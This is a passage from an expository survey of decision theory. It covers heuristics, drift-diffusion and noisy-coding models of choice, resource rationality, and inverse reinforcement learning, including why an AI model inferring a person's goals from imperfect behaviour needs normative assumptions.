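The same difficulty affects the whole approach. Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox of many rules, each suited to certain tasks. The toolbox includes take-the-best, tallying, satisficing and elimination by aspects, which Tversky himself proposed in 1972. In elimination by aspects, a person drops every option that lacks the most important feature, then every option that lacks the next, until one is left.

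Without a theory of how people select a rule, a toolbox can explain any behaviour. In the first choice of the running example, someone who compares the worst payoffs will take the sure $3,000, while someone who compares the best will take the gamble. In the second choice, someone who compares the chances of winning will take the $3,000 option, while someone who compares the prizes will take the $4,000 option. There are four possible pairs of choices, and a modeller who picks the rules after seeing which pair a person chose can account for any of them.

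Studying environments gives part of a theory of how people choose among heuristics. If people choose their rules well, they should use take-the-best where cues overlap and differ in importance, and something else where they don't. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier cite research by Arndt Bröder that found this pattern in people's inferences. Such a prediction can be tested, which makes it more useful than a list of rules. It doesn't explain how people recognise what kind of environment they are in, especially a new one.

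Choices alone may not show whether people use such rules. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) examines a rule in which a person finds the feature on which two options differ most and picks the option that is better on that feature. The person never works out the overall value of either option, but under many conditions the choices look as if they came from a utility model.

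### How few rules are enough?

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tackles the problem of flexibility by fixing a small set of rules in advance and measuring how far they can organise people's choices. None of the rules contains a number estimated from the data. Six of them compare features of the gambles:

| Rule | Sure $3,000 or 80% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 or 20% chance of $4,000 |
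|---|---|---|
| Higher worst payoff | $3,000 | no answer |
| Higher best payoff | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Higher most likely payoff | $4,000 | no answer |
| Salience | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Regret | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Disappointment | $3,000 | no answer |

Under the salience rule, a person finds the pair of possible payoffs with the sharpest contrast and picks the gamble that does better there. In the first choice, that pair is $3,000 against nothing. In the second, it is nothing against $4,000, a contrast only slightly sharper than $3,000 against nothing. Under the regret rule, a person minimises the most they could miss out on. In the first choice, they could miss $1,000 by taking the sure $3,000, or $3,000 by taking the gamble. In the second, they could miss $4,000 by choosing the chance of $3,000, but only $3,000 by choosing the chance of $4,000. The salience and regret rules each produce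 both popular answers. Under the disappointment rule, a person avoids the gamble that could fall furthest short of its most likely payoff.

The other two rules are to take the left option and to take the right option. Any choice fits one of these two, so every choice has a matching rule.

Seror assigns each of a person's choices to one rule that recommends it, so as to concentrate the choices on as few rules as possible. The index is the sum of the squares of each rule's share of the choices. It is 1 if one rule covers every choice and 0.5 if two rules cover half each. Seror applied it to 686 people who made an average of 517 choices between gambles, many of them repeated. The average index was 0.545. But the left and right rules alone would give 0.517, so the other six rules added only 0.028.

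The excess is small partly because of how the index works. Suppose someone chooses left half the time, and one of the six rules matches 60% of their choices, evenly on both sides. Assigning those choices to the rule and the rest to left and right gives 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 from left and right alone. In this simple case, a rule raises the index only if it matches more than two thirds of the choices, and a match of about 69% gives an excess of 0.028. The excess also varied widely between people. It was about 0.09 in the top quarter and close to zero in the bottom half, and nobody's choices fitted a single rule throughout.

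To check whether the excess could be due to chance, Seror fitted standard models to each person's choices, used them to simulate noisy choices, and recalculated the index. For 61.5% of people, the real index was higher than prospect theory with random errors would normally produce. The figure was 52.9% for BEAST, a model designed for this type of problem. For prospect theory, the figure fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance in which gambles each person had faced.

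Salience alone accounted for about 40% of the average excess. Salience and the most likely payoff together accounted for 71%, and adding regret brought this to 82%. The result supports the claim that many people's choices follow a few simple comparisons more closely than the standard models with random errors predict. Seror doesn't conclude that people use these rules, since the method assigns a rule to each choice after seeing it.

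Even this excess depends on the gambles. The experiment's organisers had selected problems known to produce anomalies such as Allais's. In an earlier experiment with different problems and 279 people, the excess was only 0.006. In a third, where 139 people each made 70 choices without repetition, it was 0.015. Seror also fitted a version of prospect theory to the third experiment, allowing each person a different kind of reference point. Only 1.4% of people had a higher index than that model would normally produce.

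## Noise and the cost of thinking (since the 2000s)

A toolbox of heuristics doesn't explain why people have those rules and not others, or why the same person answers the same question differently on different days. Since the 2000s, many psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have tried to explain both by the limits of the mind. They assume that the brain handles information with random error and that thinking takes time and effort, and then work out the best way to decide under those limits. Deciding this way often produces biases that earlier theories had only described.

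### Choosing as the accumulation of evidence

The oldest of these models is about how long a choice takes. In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person choosing between two options collects noisy evidence until it favours one of them strongly enough. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), write the process as follows, with the letters changed here:

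dx = m·dt + s·dW

Here x is the balance of evidence so far, which starts at zero. In each short interval dt, it moves towards the better option by a steady drift m·dt, plus a random step s·dW with a variance of s²·dt. The person takes the better option if x reaches a threshold of +b first, and the worse one if x reaches −b first. This gives two results:

chance of error = 1 / (1 + exp(2mb/s²))

average decision time = (b/m) × tanh(mb/s²)

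The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Suppose m and s are both 1, time is measured in seconds, and someone answers a series of questions, pausing for five seconds after each.

| Threshold | Errors | Average decision time | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 seconds | 8.4 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 seconds | 9.2 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 seconds | 8.5 |

A higher threshold makes decisions more accurate but slower, and in this case a threshold of about 1 gives the most correct answers per minute. George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently developed a statistical test of this kind during the Second World War, and in 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other method reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations on average.

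Some evidence also suggests that the brain works as the model describes. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome recorded neurons in monkeys that were judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Activity rose fastest in the neurons that favoured the correct direction, and the moment it reached a fixed level predicted when the monkey would respond.

For choices based on value, modellers usually make the drift proportional to the utility gap, so that m = g(U₁ − U₂). The chance of choosing the first option is then

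P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2gb(U₁ − U₂)/s²))

which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2gb/s². Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, make the same point in economists' terms: without the response times, the model reduces to the standard logit model of choice. On this account, the rationality parameter is a mixture. It rises if a person becomes more cautious, more sensitive to differences in value, or less noisy.

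### What response times add

Response times can separate some of these ingredients. Suppose two people each pick the better of two snacks 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other 3.05. With s set to 1, this accuracy implies that mb = 1 for both. Echenique and colleagues also use the fact that, if each choice scores +1 for the better option and −1 for the worse one, the average score divided by the average time equals m/b. The average score is 0.76 for both people, so m/b is 1 for the quick one and 0.25 for the slow one. The quick person therefore has a drift (m) of 1 and a threshold (b) of 1, and the slow person has a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 2.

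The Boltzmann rule treats these two people as identical, but they would behave differently under a deadline. If the slow person had to lower the threshold to 1, the model predicts that their accuracy would fall to 73%.

Response times appear to separate caution from strength of preference, which choices alone can't do. But this inference assumes that the drift reflects strength of preference, and a person who is tired or has never tasted either snack may also take in evidence slowly. Comparing one person's choices with each other is safer, since someone who takes longer over one pair of snacks than another probably finds the first pair closer in value.

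Echenique and colleagues tried their method on choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They fitted the model to 100 choices by each participant and used it to predict 40 more, getting 6% wrong. Using response times improved the predictions and made participants appear more patient than they did from their choices alone.

Researchers can learn about preferences from response times without assuming a drift-diffusion model. The condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied to Allais's problems, that one option must be ahead at every point in time, comes from *Time will tell* (2018). Many models satisfy it, including the drift-diffusion model. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

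The simplest drift-diffusion model predicts that errors take just as long as correct choices, which is often false. Errors tend to be faster in some hard tasks and slower in others. Ratcliff and others accounted for this by letting the starting point vary from one decision to the next, which produces fast errors, and letting the drift vary, which produces slow ones. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) explains slow errors by what people learn as they deliberate. If someone doesn't know how far apart two options are, and the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the options are probably close. A mistake would then matter little, so it makes sense to settle for weaker evidence, which makes slow choices more likely to be wrong.

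### Shifting attention

With moving dots, it is clear where the noisy evidence comes from. It is less clear when someone is choosing between two gambles with every number printed on the page. In 1993 Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed decision field theory, in which the noise comes from attention moving between the possible outcomes. *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* gives a simple version. At each moment, the person values each option according to what they are thinking about, and adds the difference to a running total:

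V(t) = ω₁(t)u(x₁) + ω₂(t)u(x₂)

preference for B at time t = preference for B at t − 1 + V_B(t) − V_A(t)

The attention weights ω₁ and ω₂ change from moment to moment. In the full theory, the total can also fade, which gives later thoughts more weight, or reinforce itself, which gives earlier thoughts more weight.

The theory suggests a new explanation of the running example. To someone who values money at its face amount, the 80% gamble looks $1,000 better than the sure $3,000 when they think about winning, and $3,000 worse when they think about losing. If they think about losing a fifth of the time, the average drift is 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $3,000 = $200 in favour of the gamble. If they think about losing 30% of the time, it is $200 in favour of the sure sum. In the long-odds choice, if they think about each outcome in proportion to its odds, the average drift is $50 in favour of the chance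 of $4,000. Someone who dwells on the risk of turning $3,000 into nothing will therefore tend to give both popular answers.

Attention here serves the same function as probability weighting, with the advantage that researchers can partly observe it. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that the pattern of people's eye movements changed only slightly with the amounts and probabilities on offer. This fits poorly with the version of decision field theory that Busemeyer prefers, in which people think about each combination of results in proportion to its probability. It fits a version in which attention alternates between the probabilities and the amounts, as well as decision by sampling, a 2006 theory by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown in which people judge an amount by how often it exceeds other amounts that they see or remember.

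People also look increasingly at the option they are about to choose. This may be because they have already decided, but *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* recounts experiments in which making people look longer at one option made them more likely to choose it. So a layout that draws the eye to one option can change what people choose without changing what the options are worth to them.

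### Noisy numbers

Other researchers place the noise earlier, in how the mind represents the numbers. People who glance at a cloud of dots misjudge how many there are, and their errors grow in proportion to the number. They also tend to overestimate the smaller numbers in a series and underestimate the larger ones. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) suggests that people who judge a gamble without doing the arithmetic represent sums of money in the same imprecise way, even when the sums appear as digits.

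In their model, an amount X leaves an impression equal to log X plus a random error with standard deviation ν. The person also knows from experience what amounts to expect. On the same logarithmic scale, these vary around a typical amount M with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining new evidence with prior expectations, then pulls the estimate towards M. Leaving out a constant factor that is the same for every amount, the typical estimate is

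M × (X/M)^k, where k = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

With no noise, k is 1 and the estimate is exact. If k is 0.8 and the typical amount is $10, the person will usually take $40 for about $30 and $2.50 for about $3.30. This shrinkage is a sensible correction because amounts far above the typical one are rare, so an impression of $40 is more likely to come from a smaller amount with an upward error than from a larger amount with a downward one.

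Now offer this person $10 for sure or an even chance of $20. The $20 feels like $17.40, and half of that is $8.70, so the person usually takes the $10. The prize has to reach about $23.80 before they choose the gamble half the time. In general, if C is the sure sum and p is the chance of winning X, they are indifferent when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/k)

This person looks risk-averse but wants only to make as much money as possible on average. The same shrinkage makes them look risk-seeking for losses, because an even chance of losing $20 feels like losing $8.70, which is better than losing $10 for sure.

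Expected utility theory has trouble explaining caution about such small sums. Someone with $10,000 and a square-root utility for total wealth would need a prize of only $20.005 instead of $20. A utility curve bent enough to make them need $23.80 would also make them refuse hugely favourable bets with moderately large losses, as Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. In the noisy model, the required ratio depends only on p and k, so it stays the same however small the stakes.

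Khaw and colleagues first fitted the model to a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people an even chance of a prize for five cents. One participant accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents. With ν at 0.07 and σ at 0.26, the model roughly reproduced both this figure and the gradual rise in acceptance as the prize grew.

They then had 20 Columbia students each make several hundred choices between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a larger one. The model predicts that the share choosing the gamble depends only on the ratio of the two sums. The curves for the six sure sums nearly coincided when plotted against this ratio, although the one for $31.40 was flatter. The model also fitted better than random-utility models with the same number of parameters. But there is evidence against its prediction at higher stakes.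 In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more risk-averse when real prizes rose to hundreds of dollars.

A more distinctive prediction is that people whose choices are more random should also be more risk-averse, because both traits come from ν. The students did tend to show this pattern. A 2018 replication by Garcia and colleagues also found that both traits were correlated with imprecision in a separate test of how people represent numbers. There would be no particular reason to expect these correlations if risk aversion were a taste unrelated to noise.

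De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, looked for the noise in the brain. Thirty people in a scanner chose between a sure payoff and a 55% chance of a larger one. They saw the payoffs as clouds of coins, one option after the other, so they had to remember the first. Memory adds noise, so their estimate of the first payoff should shrink more towards the middle of the range. When the gamble came first, people treated its 55% chance as a risk-neutral person would treat a 58% chance at the lowest stakes and a 37% chance at the highest. The 58% is within the margin of error of 55%, but the drop to 37% is large. A standard expected utility model can't explain why the order of presentation mattered.

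The team also used activity in the parietal cortex to estimate how precisely the brain represented the first payoff on each trial. When the signal was noisier, people chose less consistently, and their choices were 18.5 percentage points from risk neutrality, compared with 16.7 when it was less noisy. The difference is small, and the payoffs decoded from the scans correlated only weakly with the real ones, at about 0.17. The measure still matters because it estimates a person's noise from brain activity rather than from the choices that the noise is supposed to explain.

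### Noisy probabilities

The mind may represent probabilities imprecisely too. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people encode the logarithm of the odds with error, and so pull their estimates towards the odds they expect. Suppose someone expects even odds and shrinks every log-odds by 40%. An 80% chance then feels like 70%, a 25% chance like 34% and a 20% chance like 30%. If this person values money at its face amount and doesn't misjudge a certainty, the options in the running example come out as follows:

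| Option | Perceived average payout |
|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,790 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $1,020 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $1,210 |

So both popular answers can come from someone with no attitude to risk. But like prospect theory, the calculation predicts a switch even when the chances are only halved, to 50% and 40%, although McGranaghan and colleagues found that the common ratio effect disappeared in that case.

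Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, asked what kind of noise would produce the curve in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. They proved that, when the noise is small, three forces distort an estimate. The first pushes it inwards from the ends of the scale, because no estimate can be below 0% or above 100%. The second pushes it away from probabilities that the mind represents precisely, and the third pulls it towards probabilities that the person has met often. The first force can't explain the curve by itself, since it would be strongest close to 0% and 100%, where the curve's distortion disappears. For the curve to have its usual shape, the mind must represent probabilities most precisely near the ends of the scale.

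They tested this by estimating the precision at each probability without assuming any pattern. Their data came from 86 people judging the proportion of dots of one colour, 75 people pricing gambles and 153 people choosing between gambles. In all three data sets, precision was highest near 0 and 1. A model this flexible can fit almost any data, so it matters that it also predicted data left out of the fitting better than its rivals did.

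Tong and colleagues ran a new experiment with 26 people in which the proportions of dots clustered around two values. People's estimates shifted towards those values, while the estimated pattern of precision kept its shape. The experiment tested this shift only with dots, but if the same happens with gambles, a person's probability weighting depends partly on the odds they have seen recently. An analyst who treats that weighting as a fixed preference will then predict badly when the odds change.

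Noise in judging numbers would also affect tasks without risk, so the disputed experiments with Oprea's riskless mirrors matter for these theories.

### Decoys as evidence

The same approach can explain some menu effects as reasonable inferences. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* argues this for decoys. Suppose you know only that three options have values between 0 and 100, each independent of the others. Your best estimate for each is 50. If you then notice that the first option is better than the third, your estimate for the first rises to 67 and your estimate for the third falls to 33, while the second stays at 50. The first option is now the best choice, even though you haven't compared it directly with the second.

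This would explain why decoys have so little effect when people can see or taste the goods, since someone with good direct evidence has little to learn from a comparison with a decoy. But the inference depends on the options being independent. When an experimenter or a shop deliberately adds an inferior option, the comparison carries no information about the target's quality, and a person who treats it as informative is applying a generally good rule where it fails.

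### From noise to the cost of thinking

These models mostly take the amount of noise as given. But people can often reduce their errors by taking more time or effort, so we can also ask how much thinking is worthwhile. Artificial intelligence researchers faced this question early because their programs had to act before they could finish computing. In 1987 Eric Horvitz proposed that a program should weigh the expected benefit of further computation against the harm from delay. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it gets the best results of any program that could run on the same machine in the same environment.

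This definition avoids the regress that had worried Savage, because the designer has already worked out which program is best and the machine doesn't have to. For people, evolution, learning or teaching would have to select the program.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made the idea into a general method for psychology in 2020, under the name of resource rationality. They look for the procedure h* that does best among H, the procedures a person's mind can run:

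h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h]

A modeller first states the problem that the mind has to solve, then assumes a set of procedures and the time and mental effort each one takes. The modeller finds the best procedure, taking time and effort into account, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the modeller revises the assumptions and tries again.

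Computational rationality is a closely related approach. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, use it to model people who act sensibly on faulty memories. Someone who has forgotten where they last used their phone may search several unlikely places, which would seem irrational to an observer who knows where it is. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm could estimate how forgetful such a searcher was from fewer than 100 steps, but only in simulations.

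Rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed around 2003, puts a price on information. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proved that if each unit of information costs κ, the best policy is to choose at random in a particular way:

P(c) ∝ P₀(c) × exp(U(c)/κ)

where P₀(c) is how often the person chooses option c on average, over all the situations they might be in. If these averages are equal, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/κ. A person with a low β then makes many mistakes because avoiding them would cost more than they are worth. Unlike the plain Boltzmann rule, this version doesn't let an exact copy of an option take customers away from other options, provided that people know it is a copy.

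### How far to adjust a first guess

Anchoring is the best-known bias that Lieder and Griffiths explain in this way. In an experiment they described in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from the first number they consider and don't adjust it enough.

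How much adjustment is enough depends on how much effort it takes. Suppose a person knows from experience that first guesses of this kind are off by about 40 points, and that each step of adjustment removes a quarter of the remaining error. Each point of error counts as a loss of 1, and each step as a loss of 2.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of the steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
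| 2 | 22.5 | 4 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 12.7 | 8 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 12 | 19.1 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 14 | 19.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 16 | 20.0 |

The sixth step removes 2.4 points of error and is worth taking, but a seventh would remove only 1.8, so the person should stop after six. Their answer is then still about 7 points too close to the first guess. They can't add the missing 7 points, because they don't know how far out the first guess was. If it was 80 points out, six steps leave an error of 14, so more distant anchors cause a larger bias.

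The model also predicts how the bias should change. If time is short and each step carries a penalty of 4, the best plan is to stop after four steps, with an error of 12.7. If accuracy matters more, the best plan is to take more steps. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested both predictions in 2018 by varying the penalties for delay and inaccurate estimates. The bias grew as the penalty for delay rose, and shrank as the penalty for inaccuracy rose. This is better evidence for the model than anchoring alone, which many theories can explain.

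### Paying to plan

Researchers can't easily tell how many mental steps someone has taken, so they have designed tasks that record steps of planning as mouse clicks. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2023) describes one in which participants see a map of branching routes where every stop hides a gain or a loss. Before choosing a route, they can click on a stop to reveal the amount for a small fee.

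A small version shows the best plan. Suppose there are three routes, each equally likely to end in a gain of $10 or a loss of $10, and revealing a route's outcome costs $1 per click. Without clicking, you make nothing on average. Once you reveal a gain, you can take that route and stop, because no other can be better. If you reveal a loss and two routes remain, another click is worth the fee because it raises your expected result by $5. If only one route remains, you have no reason to pay for a click, because you will take that route whatever its outcome.

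So the best procedure is to look at the routes one at a time and stop at the first $10, which is Simon's satisficing with an aspiration level of $10. If a click cost $6, it would be best to pick a route without looking at any. The theory therefore provides a way to work out which rule suits which situation, which the adaptive toolbox lacked.

People's clicking is more varied. Researchers who examined the clicks by hand had sorted them into 79 strategies. An algorithm by Skirzyński and colleagues found and described four strategies, which covered half of the relevant cases, but the study didn't test whether they were optimal. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues compared people's clicks with the best possible planning. People changed their strategies from one environment to another broadly as the optimal model predicted, and the model predicted their behaviour better than any single heuristic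 did. People also departed from the optimum in systematic ways, which the researchers thought might come from further mental limits not yet identified.

### Can the right cost explain anything?

Critics of resource rationality worry about that last suggestion. If people depart from the optimal procedure, a modeller can always propose another limit that makes the departure optimal. Someone might pay $1 on Monday for a click that is worth $5 to them, and refuse the same offer on Tuesday. The modeller can say that clicking was more of an effort for them on Tuesday. A modeller could defend the optimal model in Caplin and colleagues' search experiment in the same way.

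The objection is right if the costs can change freely from case to case. If they have to stay the same, even an unknown cost function rules some behaviour out. Suppose someone earns $1 for each correct answer in one session and $2 in another, and gets a share p₁ right in the first and p₂ in the second. Let K(p) be the cost of reaching accuracy p, whatever it may be. If both levels of accuracy were the best choices for their sessions, then

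p₁ − K(p₁) ≥ p₂ − K(p₂)

2p₂ − K(p₂) ≥ 2p₁ − K(p₁)

Adding these together cancels the costs and leaves p₂ ≥ p₁. So if the person does worse when the stakes are higher, no fixed cost function can explain it. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean worked out the general conditions of this kind in 2015. People do sometimes choke under pressure, and a defender of the model could reply that high stakes make concentration harder. But the cost would then depend on the stakes, and the defender would need other evidence that it does.

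The best reply is to measure the costs or limits independently. De Hollander and colleagues did this for noise with brain scans, and Garcia and colleagues did it with a number test. Experimenters can also impose the cost themselves, as with deadlines and fees for clicks, or change something else and predict the response. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* reports that people judge amounts less precisely when the range of amounts is wider, but that precision falls by less than the range grows. The same pattern appears in an existing set of risky choices. We would expect this if people put more effort into precision when larger differences are at stake, and it counts against models with a fixed amount of noise.

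Resource rationality is best judged one model at a time. The anchoring model has an advantage over a description of the bias because it predicted how people would respond to new costs. A model lacks this advantage if its author chooses the cognitive limits after seeing the behaviour and never applies them to anything else.

### What remains of expected utility

These theories use expected utility to evaluate the procedure a person follows rather than each choice. Someone who adjusts a first guess or stops clicking at the first $10 doesn't calculate expected utilities. The modeller calculates them to find which procedure would serve that person best. A single choice made by the best available procedure can therefore violate the independence axiom, as the popular answers to the running example do.

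This changes what we should infer from a choice. Prospect theory and a noisy-coding model can both explain why a student would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. But the noisy-coding model predicts that the student would pay less if they could see the probability more clearly, perhaps as 5 marked squares in a grid of 100.

These theories still need a utility function from somewhere. Khaw and colleagues assume that people want more money, and the planning experiments pay participants according to their score, so researchers can define a mistake in both cases. They can't do this for the person choosing between the army and the priesthood, who might still have no ranking of the two careers after years of effortless thought. A resource-rational model of that choice would have to assume utilities that the person doesn't have.

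## Inferring goals from imperfect choices (from 2015)

To help someone, an assistant often has to work out that person's goals from their choices. Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a program a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and has to find the reward function that explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000.

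Copying a person's behaviour is simpler than inferring their goals, but a robot that only copies will repeat the person's mistakes and have little to guide it in unfamiliar places. A robot that has inferred that its owner wants coffee can look for a faster way to make it, or make it in a different kitchen.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward function. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It matters more when people may be making mistakes, because the same choices can then fit goals that call for different actions. In the running example, someone who takes the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000 may want only money and give certainty too much weight, or they may reason correctly but hate ending up with nothing after refusing a sure gain. An assistant making the first choice for them should take the gamble if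 they want only money, because it pays $200 more on average, and the sure $3,000 if they hate ending up with nothing that way.

A modeller therefore has to assume something about the planner, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. Modellers usually assume that the person chooses each action by the Boltzmann rule, with the total reward they can expect after the action in place of utility. The program then searches for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable.

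### A lapse on the way to dinner

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed how this can go wrong. They simulated a person called Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes close to a donut shop and goes in. Another branch is nearer to her starting point, so her route is a poor way to get a donut, and it doesn't get her to the café either.

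Evans and colleagues explain her behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 19. The turn-off for the donut shop is five steps along the short route.

| Destination | Value at the start | Value at the turning |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop, 5 steps away | 10/6 = 1.67 | |
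| Donut shop on the short route, 6 steps away | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/2 = 5.00 |
| Café by the short route, 8 steps away | 19/9 = 2.11 | 19/4 = 4.75 |
| Café by a longer route, 10 steps away | 19/11 = 1.73 | |

At the start, Alice prefers to take the short route to the café. At the turning, the donut is one step away and the café is three, so the donut looks better and she gives in. Alice doesn't foresee this change. Beth, another simulated person, has the same tastes and impatience but knows she would give in at the turning, so she takes the longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

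In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their program three trips by the same person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. A modeller who allows only for noise will conclude that the person prefers donuts and went to the café by mistake. If we ignore the routes, odds of two to one imply that donuts are worth 0.69 more than the café at β = 1. More data of the same kind would make this modeller more confident. Evans and colleagues' program, which allowed for both noise and discounting, instead gave a probability of 0.59, not much above an even chance, that the person preferred the café.

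People seem to reason similarly. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips to the café, followed by either Alice's route or Beth's, and asked them to rate several explanations. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's route was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's that she avoided it. With less background, other explanations become plausible. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

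The model treats Alice's undiscounted values as what she really wants. But her choices are also consistent with the view that she knows best what she wants when she can smell the donuts, and that her plan to eat at the café was wishful thinking.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. Together these produce a policy π, which lists what the person would do in every possible situation:

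p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching any longer would add nothing. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any goal. The observer also has no safe way to act on the person's behalf, because any choice will, under some reward function, fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

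Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as one in which the planner ignores what the person wants. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit the person's choices.

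Two of Alice's actions are enough to illustrate the explanations. At the start she heads for the café, and at the turning she goes for a donut. The table shows the reward for each action under each explanation.

| Explanation | Start: head for café | Start: head for nearer donut shop | Turning: continue to café | Turning: go for donut | How Alice decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | follows a fixed list of actions |
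| She wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | takes the action with the highest reward |
| She wants the opposite and always fails | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | takes the action with the lowest reward |

All three explanations predict Alice's behaviour perfectly, but they differ on how an assistant should help her. If she wants nothing, nothing the assistant does matters to her. If she wants exactly what she does, she needs no help. If she always fails, the assistant should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

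These explanations are simple because each consists of Alice's policy plus a line or two of code. A sensible explanation can't be much simpler, because its planner and reward function must together contain enough information to produce the same policy. Adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation gives another that is almost as simple, in which Alice prefers donuts to the café but her planner reverses her preferences before making a plan.

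The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. There is no agreed way to exclude such languages, though ordinary ones don't have this feature. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this without proving it. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are wrong, simplicity is still no reason to choose the sensible explanation over the others.

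### What a normative assumption adds

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the interpretation in which Alice always fails. The assumption that calm plans count for more than actions under temptation favours the café.

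Asking Alice what she wanted doesn't avoid the need for such assumptions. Her answer is also behaviour, and the planner that makes her always fail could also make her always say the opposite of what she wants. We have to assume that people mostly report their wants correctly. This is reasonable, but the people who defended photographs they had never chosen show that such reports can be wrong.

Normative assumptions can also be about the steps of a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a full house and will lose only if her opponent, Bob, has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls, matching his bet. Two different calculations could lead her to do this. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, in which case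 she estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it is below 50%.

An observer who could see these steps and understood what each one represented could tell which goal she had. This gives process models a use that as-if models lack.

### Learning the bias from data

A modeller who doesn't know which biases someone has might try to learn the planner along with the goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. Their simulated people moved through small mazes where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby rewards, and others misjudged the risk of slipping.

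Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals in some of the mazes. They scored each method by planning as well as possible for the goal it inferred and measuring how much of the available true reward this earned. On average, learning the planner earned 86% with the assumption of near-optimality and about 90% with known goals in some mazes. Assuming a Boltzmann planner earned 80%, and assuming a perfect one earned 67%.

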